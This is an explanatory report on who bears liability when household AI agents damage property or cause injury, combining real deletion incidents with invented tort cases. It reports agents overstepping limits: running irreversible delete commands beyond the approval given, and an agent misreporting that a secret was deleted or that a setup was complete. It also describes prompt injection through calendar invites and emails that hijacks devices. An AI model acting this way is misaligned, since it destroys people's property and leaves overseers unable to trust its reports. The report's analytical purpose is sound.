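# Who pays when a household AI agent causes physical or property harm

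## What household AI agents can do and what they have damaged

A household AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for a family on its devices, files or accounts. For example, it can turn down a thermostat, whereas a chatbot can only explain how. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) similarly reserves the word "agent" for a system that plans and acts toward a goal over several rounds, unlike a chat assistant, which only describes what somebody might do.

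Most of what agents do at home is routine and useful, such as setting reminders, dimming lights and sorting files. But they can also cause harm, for example by deleting a photo archive or leaving an alarm silent during a break-in. The cost may then fall on the family, its insurer, the company that sold the agent or another business in the supply chain. The law in the United States and the European Union determines who pays, though British law sometimes differs, and many of the rules predate the software. These rules matter even before anything goes wrong, because a company has much more reason to limit what its agent can do unsupervised if it expects to pay for the agent's mistakes.

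### How an agent reaches a home

Software can act on a house only through a connection that a person has set up. The mildest kind is an account permission, where the user signs in to a mailbox or calendar and grants the agent access to it. This access can be limited. Shapira and colleagues give the example of read-only access to a Google Calendar, which lets an agent look up a dentist's appointment but not cancel it.

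Smart-home links work similarly, except that the linked account controls equipment. Ring tells customers that once they link its alarm to Alexa, they can arm or disarm it by speaking to an Amazon Echo. Hobbyists go further. Bhutani (2026), in *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, describes connecting Anthropic's model Claude to Home Assistant, a program that runs a home's devices from a local server. Bhutani used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The aim was to get help with orphaned device entries and broken automations, but a model with enough access to repair automations can usually break them too.

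An agent on a computer has the broadest reach. It can type commands into a terminal, a text window where a single line can rename, move or delete thousands of files. Files deleted that way normally skip the trash folder. Some agents can also control the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic tells users of its Cowork agent to be especially cautious with that feature, because Claude then clicks and types directly, and to avoid giving the agent access to sensitive files such as financial documents.

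*Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026) treats Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+ as the two market leaders for running a home. Both operate smart devices, shop online and set reminders. Gemini's basic version is free, while Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for Amazon Prime members. Alexa+ reached Germany in May 2026, and Google planned to start selling a Gemini speaker there in August for about 120 euros, according to *Ich rede täglich mit Gemini* (SmartHome Kompass, 2026). Apple is the latest entrant. *Apple launches hub as Anthropic issues connected home AI risk warning* (Sellers, 2026) reported the launch of its hub in October, and Apple lists a smart display named HomeView with Siri AI and smart home controls. The products still have flaws. *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (Diaz, 2026) described a large set of fixes at the end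 of October for Gemini for Home, which had been struggling.

Claude Cowork and OpenClaw are two frequently mentioned agents for home computers. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 as a general-purpose agent that reads, changes and creates files on a user's machine (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, became widely popular late that month. It is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own machine, where it can read email, manage calendars and execute commands. Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that its Austrian creator then joined OpenAI and handed the project to an open-source foundation. The user chooses which company's model to use with it, so a family that loses something because of OpenClaw may struggle to say whose product failed.

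### Authority and default settings

An agent's authority is the set of actions it can take without asking a person first. A company can set this authority separately for closely related actions. Ring, for example, lets a customer arm its alarm by asking Alexa, but requires a four-digit passcode as well to disarm it. Alexa therefore has authority to arm the alarm but not to disarm it. This makes sense because wrongly disarming the alarm leaves the house unprotected, while wrongly arming it is a nuisance.

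An agent's authority is narrower than its access. It may have access to every file in a folder but still have to ask before deleting one. The agent can only damage what it has access to, and its authority determines how much of that damage it can do before anyone checks.

Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw instance on a personal machine has access by default to all local files, credentials and services. Google's Antigravity, a tool that writes software on request, has a Turbo mode that skips confirmations, but the user has to switch it on. The two products can end up with the same authority on the same laptop, and courts and insurers may care whether the user chose that authority or just left a default unchanged. Requiring approval has limits too, since a prompt protects only people who leave it on and read it.

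### The losses so far

The clearest household case dates from 7 February 2026, when Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. In a post quoted by dev.ua, Davidov says the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files and he gave it. The agent then deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photos, more than 15,000 of them according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

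In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore quotes a screenshot in which the agent attributes the loss to "rm -rf", a terminal command that removes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. The script had run the command on what the message described as a separate, empty folder, but which was actually the existing photo directory. The photos were not in the trash, and they had also disappeared from iCloud, Apple's online storage, presumably because synchronised folders pass on deletions too. Apple's support staff then pointed Davidov to a feature that restores an earlier state of the storage, and the photos came back.

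The permission prompt in this case did not prevent the harm, because the user's approval covered temporary Office files and the harmful command affected something else. Nearly all of this account rests on Davidov's own posts, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the deletion as an allegation. The agent's confession is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is more text from the same model and not a log of what the computer did.

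Late in 2025, Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive belonging to a photographer and graphic designer in Greece. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him only as Tassos M. He knew a little web code and wanted a program to sort his pictures into folders by rating. While clearing the project's cache, a store of temporary files, the agent ran its delete command on the top level of the D: drive instead of the project folder. He had Turbo mode on, so no confirmation appeared. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* adds that the command included a "quiet" option that suppresses warnings, and that the recovery program Recuva could not restore his media.

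Accounts of this case differ on details that would matter to a claim. TechRadar calls Tassos M a developer, which would suggest a professional who knew the risks. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* gets his occupation right but records an "irreversible" loss and leaves out his backups. The Register, which spoke to him, reports that he had copies of most of the material on another drive, so his net loss was probably small, although the deletion was total. Google told The Register that it was aware of the report and was investigating, which confirms neither the cause nor the extent of the damage. Tassos M blamed both the user, for trusting the tool, and the tool's creator, for designing it without guardrails against obviously dangerous commands.

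In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber pages. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary copy. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which would have left a person watching the screen little chance to step in.

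The worst outcome has the weakest evidence, a single bug report that nobody else has confirmed. In June 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, posted *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D* (2026) on the company's forum. The user had moved the Windows desktop to a second drive, and the report blames the agent for deleting more than thirty years of files there. Recovery software produced files that would not open, and Windows had no earlier versions. If the report is accurate, Davidov fared better than this user because of a backup feature, not because the agent behaved any better.

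Public reports of this kind contain only the user's account and a few screenshots. *Agents of Chaos* is more detailed because the people who ran the agents also kept the records. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents built on OpenClaw. The agents had their own email accounts, file storage and unrestricted use of the command line. They ran on isolated virtual machines, so no household lost anything.

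In one trial, a researcher who did not own the agent gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails and eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it did after the researcher approved twice. The reset cut the agent off from its own mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The agent reported that the secret had been deleted, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. A household agent could likewise receive instructions from people who don't own it, such as guests, children and anyone who can send an email to an address it reads.

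Another trial destroyed nothing but is closer to what might happen in an ordinary week. A researcher asked an agent to monitor a file. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. In a related test, two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for at least nine days. A family could easily give an open-ended instruction like "keep checking whether the back door is shut" and forget about it while the software keeps running.

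Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Their researchers were also trying to cause trouble, unlike most families. But the agents had a weakness that would also matter in a home. They acted on their own in sub-tasks such as sending email or managing files, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence, so an instruction to "ask if unsure" would be of little use.

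All of these are losses of data. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a household agent causing a burglary, fire or flood by its own mistake. TWICE's *The AI Risk Nobody in Consumer Electronics Is Talking About*, a trade magazine article, describes an agent that misreads occupancy data and disarms the security system, and another that turns the heating up to dangerous levels, but it presents both as possibilities. Researchers have shown that an attacker can gain control of household devices through an agent. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) records a demonstration in which they hijacked Gemini and operated smart-home devices. Google has since acted to mitigate the weakness.

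The lack of reports might mean that such accidents are rare, or that nobody recognises them. Li, an actuary, points out that agents leave a thin audit trail, citing an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. A deleted inbox can at least be linked to the software that managed it, but a pipe that bursts because an agent turned off the heating looks like any other burst pipe. An insurance adjuster who finds the heating off in January has no particular reason to ask what turned it off.

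### Who might pay

AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, as Li notes, so a person or a company has to pay for the harm they cause. The household is the first candidate, because it bears its own losses unless a rule shifts them to someone else. The developer, meaning the company that sells or supplies the agent under its own name, could also have to pay. So could the model maker, if a different company built the underlying model, and the device maker, which produced the alarm, lock, thermostat or other equipment that the agent operates. Insurers may pay first and then seek reimbursement from someone else.

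A few legal and insurance terms describe how the money moves between them:

- Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care.
- Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless.
- A warranty is a seller's promise about a product, and a buyer can claim under the contract if the product falls short of it.
- First-party cover is insurance that pays for the policyholder's own loss.
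- Liability cover is insurance that pays what the policyholder owes to other people.
- The deductible, which British insurers call the excess, is the first part of a loss, and the policyholder bears it.
- Subrogation is an insurer's right, after paying a claim, to sue whoever caused the loss in the policyholder's place.

The developer's share is the fraction of a loss that the developer ends up paying after accounting for contracts, insurance and lawsuits. It can be far smaller than the share of fault a court would assign to the developer. A family may have a good claim and never bring it, or its insurer may pay and decide that suing a software company over a few thousand dollars is not worth the legal fees.

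### Three invented cases

This report has no real cases of physical damage to draw on, and most of the real data losses ended well, so it uses three fictional households to trace who pays, from start to finish. All the figures are invented too. Each household has a home insurance policy with a $1,000 deductible.

| Invented case | The family's instruction | What the agent does | The loss |
|---|---|---|---|
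| ALARM | Stop this evening's notifications | Disarms the burglar alarm | Thieves take goods worth $12,000 and break a $2,000 door |
| PHOTOS | Tidy up a laptop | Permanently deletes the family photos | A recovery firm charges $2,500 and saves some of them |
| HEATING | Cut the energy bill during a January absence | Turns the heating off | A pipe bursts and does $30,000 of damage at home and $8,000 in the flat below |

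The loss in ALARM is $14,000, and the agent's action led to it through the acts of criminals. Requiring a passcode, as Ring does, would have prevented the loss unless the family had given the agent the code for convenience. In that case, the family's conduct would be in question along with the design of two companies' products.

PHOTOS follows Davidov's case until his luck changed. The only invoice is for $2,500, but most families would consider the pictures the firm could not save the real loss. It is far from settled whether the law compensates for deleted files at all.

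In HEATING, the agent turned the heating off, which technically followed the instruction to cut the bill, but it did not allow for frost. Any adult in a cold climate would have taken that precaution as part of the request. The losses total $38,000, including $8,000 suffered by a neighbour who never bought the agent, never accepted its terms of service and may not have known that it existed.

In one variant, the agent silences a smoke alarm, a fire breaks out, and a guest is injured. This variant has no dollar figure because bodily injury changes the legal position so much that a figure would only distract from it.

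These amounts are large compared with the price of the products. A year of Alexa+ at the full rate costs about $240, so the loss in HEATING equals roughly 158 years of subscription fees. If one household in 158 had a HEATING accident each year, a developer that charged this price and bore the losses in full would spend all its subscription revenue on them.

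## Whether the harmful act is the user's, the developer's or someone else's

After the burst pipe in HEATING, the family, the developer and the thermostat's maker can all blame one another, and they will probably mix up three questions. The question of cause is which events had to happen for the pipe to burst, and the family's instruction, the agent's command and the frost all qualify. The question of attribution is whose act the law considers the agent's command to be. The question of fault is who took less care than they should have.

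If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer usually has to pay, even if it hired and trained the driver well, because the law attributes the driver's act to the employer. But a family that gives a sensible instruction can owe nothing in negligence, even if the instruction sets off a chain of events that leads to harm.

Cause is sometimes the hardest of these to establish. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude copies itself, consults agents built on other companies' models and coordinates with Alexa. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify which one approved using that connection. A simpler home could have the same problem. If an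 AI agent, the thermostat's own schedule and an energy company's savings programme can all change the temperature, the family needs a record of which one did.

English law may ease this burden a little. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, published a legal statement on AI harms that does not bind courts (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to one harm, a claimant may only have to show that a party's conduct "materially contributed" to it.

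### Why nobody can sue the agent

No one can sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. Statutes in Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personhood (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*), and the UK taskforce concluded that AI is not a legal person under English law either.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025).

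Jurors may still want to blame the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and divide the fault in two invented cases. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the user's share, the victim's share or both went up. Much of this is arithmetic, because the remaining shares must still total 100%. But after the researchers allowed for that, 26 of 95 verdicts still shifted extra blame to the user or victim.

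One participant put 65% of the fault on an agent for deleting business data without asking, and none on the company behind it, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". These online volunteers did not deliberate as real juries do, so their percentages don't predict verdicts. But the results suggest that a developer could benefit if jurors see its product as an independent culprit.

Some scholars would make AI systems legally answerable. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and defend lawsuits, and losing money would impede the goals of the AIs in charge. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that attributing an AI's conduct to people and companies already achieves the practical aims of personhood. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that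 non-human legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always operated through human officeholders whom the law can find and replace. For a neighbour with a flooded flat, the more immediate difficulty is money, since a new defendant would not help if it could not pay.

### Ways to attribute what an agent does

The most familiar approach is to treat the agent as a product. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that a language model that defames someone resembles a badly designed product more than a careless journalist. The developer is then responsible for the design, and nobody has to decide what the software intended. Justice Traynor of California gave an economic argument for this approach in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, reasoning that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among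 its customers.

The objection to a product claim is partly that software may not count as a product. American courts traditionally treated it as information or a service, although Gervais and Nay describe recent AI cases that analyse it as a designed product, and the EU's new directive expressly covers software. A product claim also normally requires a defect, which the next section discusses. It is also an awkward way to divide responsibility when the harm grew out of a long exchange between the user and the agent.

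Another approach treats the agent as a servant and applies vicarious liability, which makes one person pay for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for owing the entire award.

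But the UK taskforce concluded that vicarious liability cannot arise from an AI's acts, because it requires another legal person to be liable first. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) observes that the American definition of agency likewise involves two "persons". It is also unclear who the employer would be. The family gives a household agent its tasks, but the developer trained it and can retrain it. Ayres and Balkin would hold people who use AI responsible when its risks materialise, and those people could include a family. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the company that deploys the system as the employer. In HEATING, the choice of employer could decide who pays the neighbour's $8,000, even if both possible employers had been careful.

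The law on animals offers a third model. A person bitten by a dog sues its owner or keeper, because the dog can't be a defendant. The traditional American rule makes the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable, but the keeper of a pet only if they knew or had reason to know that it was dangerous. By analogy, a family that had already seen its agent misread instructions would be more exposed to liability than a new customer. Mukherjee and Chang use animals only to illustrate that non-persons can't be sued, not to propose who should pay. The comparison is also limited because a developer can change the behavior of the agents it has sold almost overnight with an update, while a breeder has no such control over the dogs it has sold.

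*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) bases its analysis on how the user and the system interacted. If the user controls each step, the software is a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, the agent resembles an independent contractor, whose customer is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent pursues an aim the user never accepted, it resembles an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning work for one's own purposes, for which the employer is not liable. If the agent recommends an action and the user carries it out, Yao draws on the law on professionals who rely on consultants.

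To sort a case, a court would examine the log of the interaction and ask:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Do the agent's steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the permissions the agent had?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as doing something irreversible or affecting a third party, without confirmation?

Yao applies this to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept. He had authorised the goal but not that way of reaching it, so more of the responsibility would fall on the companies that let the agent make that commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation. In HEATING, too, turning the heating off was a means to the family's goal, and nobody confirmed it even though it put a neighbour's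 property at risk.

Yao's human analogies are weak because they assume the injured person has someone else to sue. A customer is not liable for a contractor's methods, but the injured person can still claim against the contractor. With an AI agent there is no contractor, so the analogy only establishes that the user is not liable. Yao fills this gap by basing liability on the developer's design choices, which brings back much of product law. The scheme also depends on a log that the developer often controls. Yao would let courts hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging, but concedes that nobody has tested the framework against the outcomes of court cases.

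Each of these theories still needs a standard for judging what happened. Ayres and Balkin argue that because software has no intentions, the law should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people who design and use it, and that nobody should owe less care because they substituted an AI for a human. Gervais and Nay object that this kind of view underestimates how readily the law already constructs or imputes intent. The disagreement matters for crimes and contracts, but hardly for a burst pipe, because negligence does not depend on what anyone intended. Letting the pipes freeze falls short of reasonable care, so the remaining question is whether the developer, the family or both should have prevented it.

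### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, began as bill AB 316 and has been in force since January 2026.

The section still lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was at fault. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts would read the bill as excluding such evidence. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that the bill does not exclude it, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025).

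The law's practical effect is probably modest, although *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblymember Krell's office, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail". The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the banned argument. The law also creates no new ground for suing, so a plaintiff must still prove negligence by showing that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage.

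California's ban on this defence extends to anyone who "used" the AI. If the neighbour in HEATING sues the family there, the family cannot answer that the agent acted on its own, any more than the developer can. Baker Botts, a law firm, warns businesses that the ban applies even if they had little insight into how a vendor's model works, and most families have even less insight than businesses do.

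Under the ban, a developer can't argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which may amount to much the same defence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) identified unpredictable behaviour as something courts might struggle with. One answer, which Yao credits to the legal scholar Anat Lior, is to define the foreseeable event broadly. Anyone selling software that controls heating can predict that it will sometimes turn the heating off at the wrong time, even if they can't predict the exact commands it will issue.

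### Dividing the fault

Most American states use some form of comparative fault, which reduces victims' compensation by their own share of the fault. Someone who loses $100,000 and bears 10% of the fault can recover $90,000. In many states, victims get nothing if they bear half or more of the fault, or in some states more than half. A few states, including Maryland, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who bears even 1% of the fault gets nothing. In England, "contributory negligence" refers to a rule that only reduces the award. The UK taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing about avoidable hazards on it.

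In HEATING, the family's instruction to "cut the energy bill" set a goal but left the method open, and turning off the heating is probably the most obvious way to do it in January. That counts against both sides, since the family could have mentioned the pipes and the developer could have built in a minimum temperature. It seems fairer to put more of the fault on the developer, because it can solve the problem once for every customer, while each family would have to remember it. Nothing in the facts suggests that this family widened the agent's authority.

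ALARM is nearly the reverse. "Stop this evening's notifications" has a fairly clear everyday meaning, and few people would expect it to disarm a burglar alarm. The family's position would be weaker if it had given the agent the passcode. Yao suggests that an informed and specific decision to relax control can increase the user's share of the fault, though it does not excuse a design that places no limits on how the agent uses that freedom. It should therefore matter whether the family overrode a clear warning or only entered the code in response to a setup prompt.

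The burglars complicate the sum. Suppose a jury puts 50% of the fault on them, 30% on the developer and 20% on the family, and the police never find them. States differ on whether a jury may assign a share to a criminal at all. If it may, the $14,000 loss could fall in very different ways:

| Rule | What the developer pays the family |
|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 |
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $4,200 |
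| The others absorb the burglars' share in proportion to their own fault | $8,400 |
| Joint and several liability | $11,200 |

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award, minus the victim's own share, from any one defendant. The rule above it in the table divides the missing 50% between the developer and the family in a ratio of three to two. Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of proportional division in several American statutes and court decisions. In one California case, the court split an insolvent defendant's share between another defendant and the injured driver, who was partly to blame. The developer pays between nothing and 80% of the loss, depending on the row, although its conduct is the same in every row.

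One scenario that Nguyen and colleagues tested resembles PHOTOS. A restaurant owner asks an agent to fix a slow website, and the agent frees up space on a shared server by deleting a neighbour's business records. The neighbour had ignored two emails recommending backups. When participants could not assign fault to the AI, they gave the neighbour an average of 41% of the fault. The researchers had written the facts to imply about 50%, so the figure cannot show what a typical jury would do. Still, a family with only one copy of its photos can expect the developer to point out the lack of a backup.

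### When an outsider gives the instruction

In another version of ALARM, a burglar sends the family an email containing text meant for the agent. The agent reads the inbox, mistakes the text for an instruction and disarms the alarm. The burglar is clearly at fault but will probably never pay.

The developer could argue that the crime was a superseding cause, a later event so independent that it relieves earlier parties of liability. This argument is weak when the crime is the risk that the developer should have guarded against. People buy alarms to protect against burglars, and researchers have already taken control of household devices by hiding instructions in a Gemini calendar invitation. Ayres and Balkin argue more generally that designers should be held responsible for foreseeable misuse. A developer would have a better case if the attacker used a previously unknown technique that reasonable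 safeguards would not have stopped.

Section 1714.46 would prevent a California developer from arguing in its defense that the agent caused the harm autonomously, but the developer could still argue that the burglar was at fault. If the jury assigned 70% of the fault to the burglar, a developer that pays only its own share would owe at most 30% of the loss.

The family has done little wrong. People have to open email, so doing it hardly seems careless. The disarming served an aim that the family never accepted, so under Yao's scheme the family would not be responsible and the developer would be responsible for the design. The family's position would be worse if it had dismissed a specific warning about letting the agent act on messages from strangers.

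### The neighbour and the guest

The neighbour in HEATING did not choose the agent or write the instruction, so the family and the developer cannot reduce the neighbour's damages by arguing that the neighbour was partly at fault. The developer's terms of service may restrict what the family can claim, but they do not bind the neighbour.

Suppose a household AI agent causes a $30,000 loss to the family using it and an $8,000 loss to a neighbour, and a jury puts 30% of the fault on the family and 70% on the developer. The family could recover $21,000 of its loss under comparative fault, but nothing in a state with contributory negligence. The neighbour is entitled to the full $8,000 under either rule. If each defendant pays only its own share, the family owes the neighbour $2,400 and the developer owes $5,600. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the full amount from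 whichever defendant can pay.

The neighbour still has to prove that somebody was at fault, unless a strict product claim is available. In a claim against the family, the neighbour must show that the instruction or the lack of supervision was careless. In England, the family would not be vicariously liable for the agent's mistake. The exception is a non-delegable duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, which a person cannot escape by handing the task to an AI. A family trying to save on heating probably owes no such duty to the flat below.

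The care expected of a family may depend on what it can foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that users often can't foresee an agent's individual decisions but may be able to foresee the steps a task normally requires. A family that asks an agent to save money, for example, can surely foresee that it might turn down the heating. The paper also predicts that negligence claims against users will become more relevant as the dangers of agents become better known. Ayres and Balkin, writing about defamation, suggest that reliance on a model could become reasonable as errors become rare. Both could be right about different households. It may be sensible for a family to leave a proven agent in charge of the thermostat, but perhaps not if the family is ignoring a widely reported fault.

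Suing the model maker would be harder, at least in England. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, so that victims can collect from a company with money. The proposal would also apply to households. If the family in HEATING had used free software with no solvent company behind it, the neighbour could demand the full $8,000 from the family, even if a jury had assigned the family only 10% of the fault. The family's liability insurance might pay, but an uninsured household would have to pay the money itself.

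A guest hurt in a fire after the agent silenced the smoke alarm is in a similar position to the neighbour, except that the guest's injury is physical. The guest can claim against the developer, and against the household if it failed to take proper care. Some American states require less care toward social guests than toward customers, but a host who knew the alarm was off and did not mention it would probably be liable almost anywhere. A host who did not know would have a much better defence, unless the agent had sent a message about it that nobody read.

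## When an agent's mistake counts as a product defect

The neighbour with the flooded flat and the guest hurt in the fire would have an easier claim if the agent counted as a defective product, because the developer's liability could then be strict. A mistake alone does not make an agent defective, though. All agents make mistakes, and the developer owes compensation only if its agent was less safe than the law requires.

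### Whether software is a product in the United States

American product law developed around physical objects. State courts often take their rules from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The second Restatement's examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair. The third defines a product as "tangible personal property" and adds items such as electricity when people buy and use them in a similar way. A household agent fits this definition badly because it often runs on the developer's servers, and the family pays a monthly fee without receiving an object.

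Courts have also refused to treat ideas and information as products, partly to protect free speech. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who fell gravely ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, and suggested that software might be more like the charts when it fails to work as designed.

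The best-known decision about AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son became absorbed in it and died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service, but on 21 May 2025 the judge ruled that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Her complaints about the design included the lack of age checks or any way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms.

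This ruling only allowed the case to continue. The company had asked the judge to dismiss it before anyone presented evidence, and at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Garcia did not yet have to prove that the app was defective or that it caused the death. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an early appeal, as the National Law Review notes. SoftwareSeni's *Beyond Section 230* reports that Character.AI agreed to settle several suits in January 2026. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlements make it less likely that an appeal court will review this one.

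Lawyers disagree about how far the law has moved since. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a "switch in mindset from service to product". According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), Garcia carries over an approach from social media cases, in which courts look at what a feature does. AI companies still contest this shift. In May 2026 Google asked a judge to dismiss a suit over its Gemini chatbot, arguing that complaints about design were really about the chatbot's output (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). In October OpenAI argued more broadly, telling a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product at all (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

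Two other results from 2026 do not establish that software is a product. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, a verdict that SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls a landmark, but negligence does not depend on whether a platform is a product. In April a federal judge let a suit over ChatGPT and a murder-suicide continue, but the argument was about a parallel case in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). As of early December 2026, no American appeals court appears to have decided whether a household agent is a product.

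A household agent is probably easier to treat as a product than a chatbot. The chatbot suits concern words that affected a reader, which is why the companies invoke free speech. In ALARM the software sent a command that switched off the alarm, so the family's complaint is about a function, like a complaint about faulty brakes, rather than about words that persuaded someone. The developer could still argue that it sells a service by subscription. However, the Florida court noted that the state already applies strict liability to companies that lease out goods, and that this liability protects foreseeable bystanders as well as buyers. The neighbour in HEATING would be such a bystander.

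In Garcia, the judge also let the claim against Google proceed, on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app. The plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the design and provided computing services that the app could not run without. It would not have been enough for the app to use similar technology that Google had made public. A model maker that works closely with a developer on a household agent could face the same claim. One that sells the same access to anyone who pays has a better defence, unless the model itself is defective.

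### Testing the design of the agent in ALARM

American law recognises three types of product defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked bottle in a sound batch, and the maker is liable even if it was careful. When an agent misunderstands an instruction, courts are more likely to see a design defect, because every customer has the same software with the same tendency to misunderstand. A family might still argue that the agent departed from its design, which would make the mistake a manufacturing defect.

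Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* contains the usual test for a design defect. A design is defective if the seller could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and if the product is not reasonably safe without it. Courts compare the two designs using a risk-utility test, which weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost and inconvenience of preventing it.

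The risk in ALARM was foreseeable because the developer gave the agent a way to disarm burglar alarms and knew that it would receive loosely worded requests. The obvious alternative is to have the agent ask before disarming. Ring already requires a passcode for the same action, so the developer would struggle to argue that a safeguard is impractical.

Whether the lack of a confirmation prompt makes the agent unreasonably dangerous depends on the details. Suppose the agent disarms the alarm 300 times a year and each confirmation takes five seconds. The family spends 25 minutes a year answering, worth $8.33 at $20 an hour. The burglary cost $14,000, so the prompt is worth having if it prevents at least one such burglary a year for every 1,680 homes, which it might not do.

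Suppose the agent asks only when the family has not mentioned the alarm, which happens six times a year. The time spent answering falls to 30 seconds a year, worth about 17 cents, so preventing one burglary a year in 84,000 homes would justify the prompts. The family's lawyer should propose this narrower prompt. It would have caught the mistake, since the family mentioned only notifications, and the developer could hardly object that it is inconvenient.

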